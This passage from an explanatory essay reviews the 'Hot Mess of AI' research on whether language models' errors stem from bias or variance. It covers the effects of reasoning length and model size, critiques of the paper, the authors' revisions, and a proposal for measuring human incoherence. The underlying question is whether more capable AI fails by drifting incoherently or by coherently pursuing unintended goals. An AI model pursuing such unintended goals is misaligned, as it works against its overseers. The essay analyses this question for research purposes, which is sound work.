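That doesn't mean extra reasoning causes inconsistency, since a model may reason for longer when it happens to start badly or can't settle on an answer. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. In Ge and colleagues' experiment, too, reasoning models' choices hardly depended on the order of the options.

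The paper also reports the share of science questions on which a model changed its answer at least once, but this share rises with the number of samples. Over 30 samples, a model with a 4% switching rate on every question would change its answer at least once on about 45% of them.

### Larger models

The evidence on size is mixed. In the Qwen3 family (up to 32 billion parameters), larger models were less incoherent on easy general-knowledge questions but more incoherent on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues call this trend noisy. Both bias and variance fell as models grew, but on hard questions variance fell more slowly, so it made up a larger share of the remaining error. The Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, while the Llama 3 models didn't become more incoherent on the hardest general-knowledge questions. Reasoning length predicted incoherence better than size did.

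Incoherence increased more clearly with model size in an artificial task. Hägele and colleagues trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. They started each model from 4,096 different points and measured where it ended up. Larger models ended closer to the target, but bias fell much faster than variance as model size increased.

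This test provides little evidence about switching, however. The models ran at a temperature of 0, so the same starting point should always lead to the same endpoint. The variance comes from differences between starting points, so a model could have high variance without ever giving two answers to the same question.

### The critics and the authors' reply

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a 2026 critique, objects that a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as extremely coherent. This is correct and follows from the definition. Conversely, a model that almost never errs can have an incoherence score close to 1 if its rare errors are scattered. A high score therefore doesn't mean a system is too disorganized to pursue a goal.

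The critique also disputes the link between bias and wrong goals. In the artificial task, a small model misses the target because it can't follow the path, not because it is aiming at something else. Likewise, a model that always gets a chemistry question wrong doesn't know the answer. High bias could indicate an unintended goal, but on tests of knowledge and skill it more often indicates that the model lacks them.

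The critique argues that coherence stayed the same or improved with model size in most of the experiments, and that the paper's summary emphasized the exceptions. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest group.

One of the paper's authors replied, agreeing with some of these points. The author wrote that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise, and accepted that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligent AI. In the conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI*, the team had written that models become more incoherent the longer they reason. They now write that the models' failures become more incoherent, and they call the measure "error-incoherence." In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues describe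 the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent" and acknowledge that the method needs questions with well-defined correct answers.

The revision fixes the name, but the paper still cites the 2023 survey as evidence that more intelligent systems are often more incoherent. A commenter on the critique pointed out that the survey mixes at least two notions of coherence. A doctor who cares about her patients, her research and her children has no single goal, so she might rank low on the survey's first description of coherence. But if she balances the three well, she isn't undermining herself, so she should rank high on the last description. Neither description matches the share of error due to variance, so the survey and the experiments can't confirm each other.

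Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, accepts that answers vary more on complex tasks but denies that high variance amounts to incoherence. She worries more about models that pass every check while their answers gradually drift from the truth. She founded a company that develops a method for detecting such drift. The decomposition would count this drift as bias if researchers had up-to-date correct answers, so her objection applies mainly where they don't. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that a model may fail because it has lost track of an earlier instruction, because it never looked for information it needed, or because it weighed the information badly. Repeating the instruction just before the decision would help identify the first kind of failure, but this proposal is untested.

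Error-incoherence also can't detect the inconsistencies that experimenters have measured in people's preferences. A choice between two lotteries usually has no correct answer, so there is no error to split into bias and variance. A model that preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A every time would also have no variance, even though its preferences form a cycle.

The measure captures how much of a model's error would disappear if someone averaged many of its answers. When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers and the bias stayed the same. This is useful to a developer who can ask the same question repeatedly, but it has little to do with whether the model is more coherent than a person.

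### The missing human measurement

Nobody gave these tasks to people, so the results can't show whether a model is more or less coherent than they are. Each person could answer each question twice rather than 30 times, because the general formula needs only a switching rate and an error rate. If people got 30% of the answers wrong and changed their answer on 24% of the questions, their incoherence would be 0.24/(2 × 0.30), or 40%.

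A model with an error rate of 10% and a switching rate of 12% would have an incoherence of 60%. It would look less coherent than these people, even though it makes a third as many errors and changes its answer half as often. The fairest comparison is with people who are about as accurate as the model, because when accuracy is equal, incoherence and the switching rate rank choosers in the same order. Researchers could use a separate set of questions to match people and the model on accuracy, and should report the error and switching rates alongside incoherence.

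They would also need to calculate incoherence for each person before averaging, because pooling everyone's answers counts disagreement between people as variance. If 70% of people always answered a question correctly and the other 30% always got it wrong, nobody would switch answers, but the pooled incoherence would be 70%.

Memory is a bigger problem here than with lotteries, because people may easily recognize a science question and repeat their first answer. A gap of several weeks would help if nobody looks up the answers in between. The model and the people should answer in the same format, either single answers or probabilities, and the model's prompt should vary only if the people's instructions do.

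Researchers could test whether greater ability brings more incoherence by giving specialists and non-specialists the same questions and comparing how often each group switches answers and makes errors. They could also time the answers to see whether people, like the models, vary more on the questions that take them longest.
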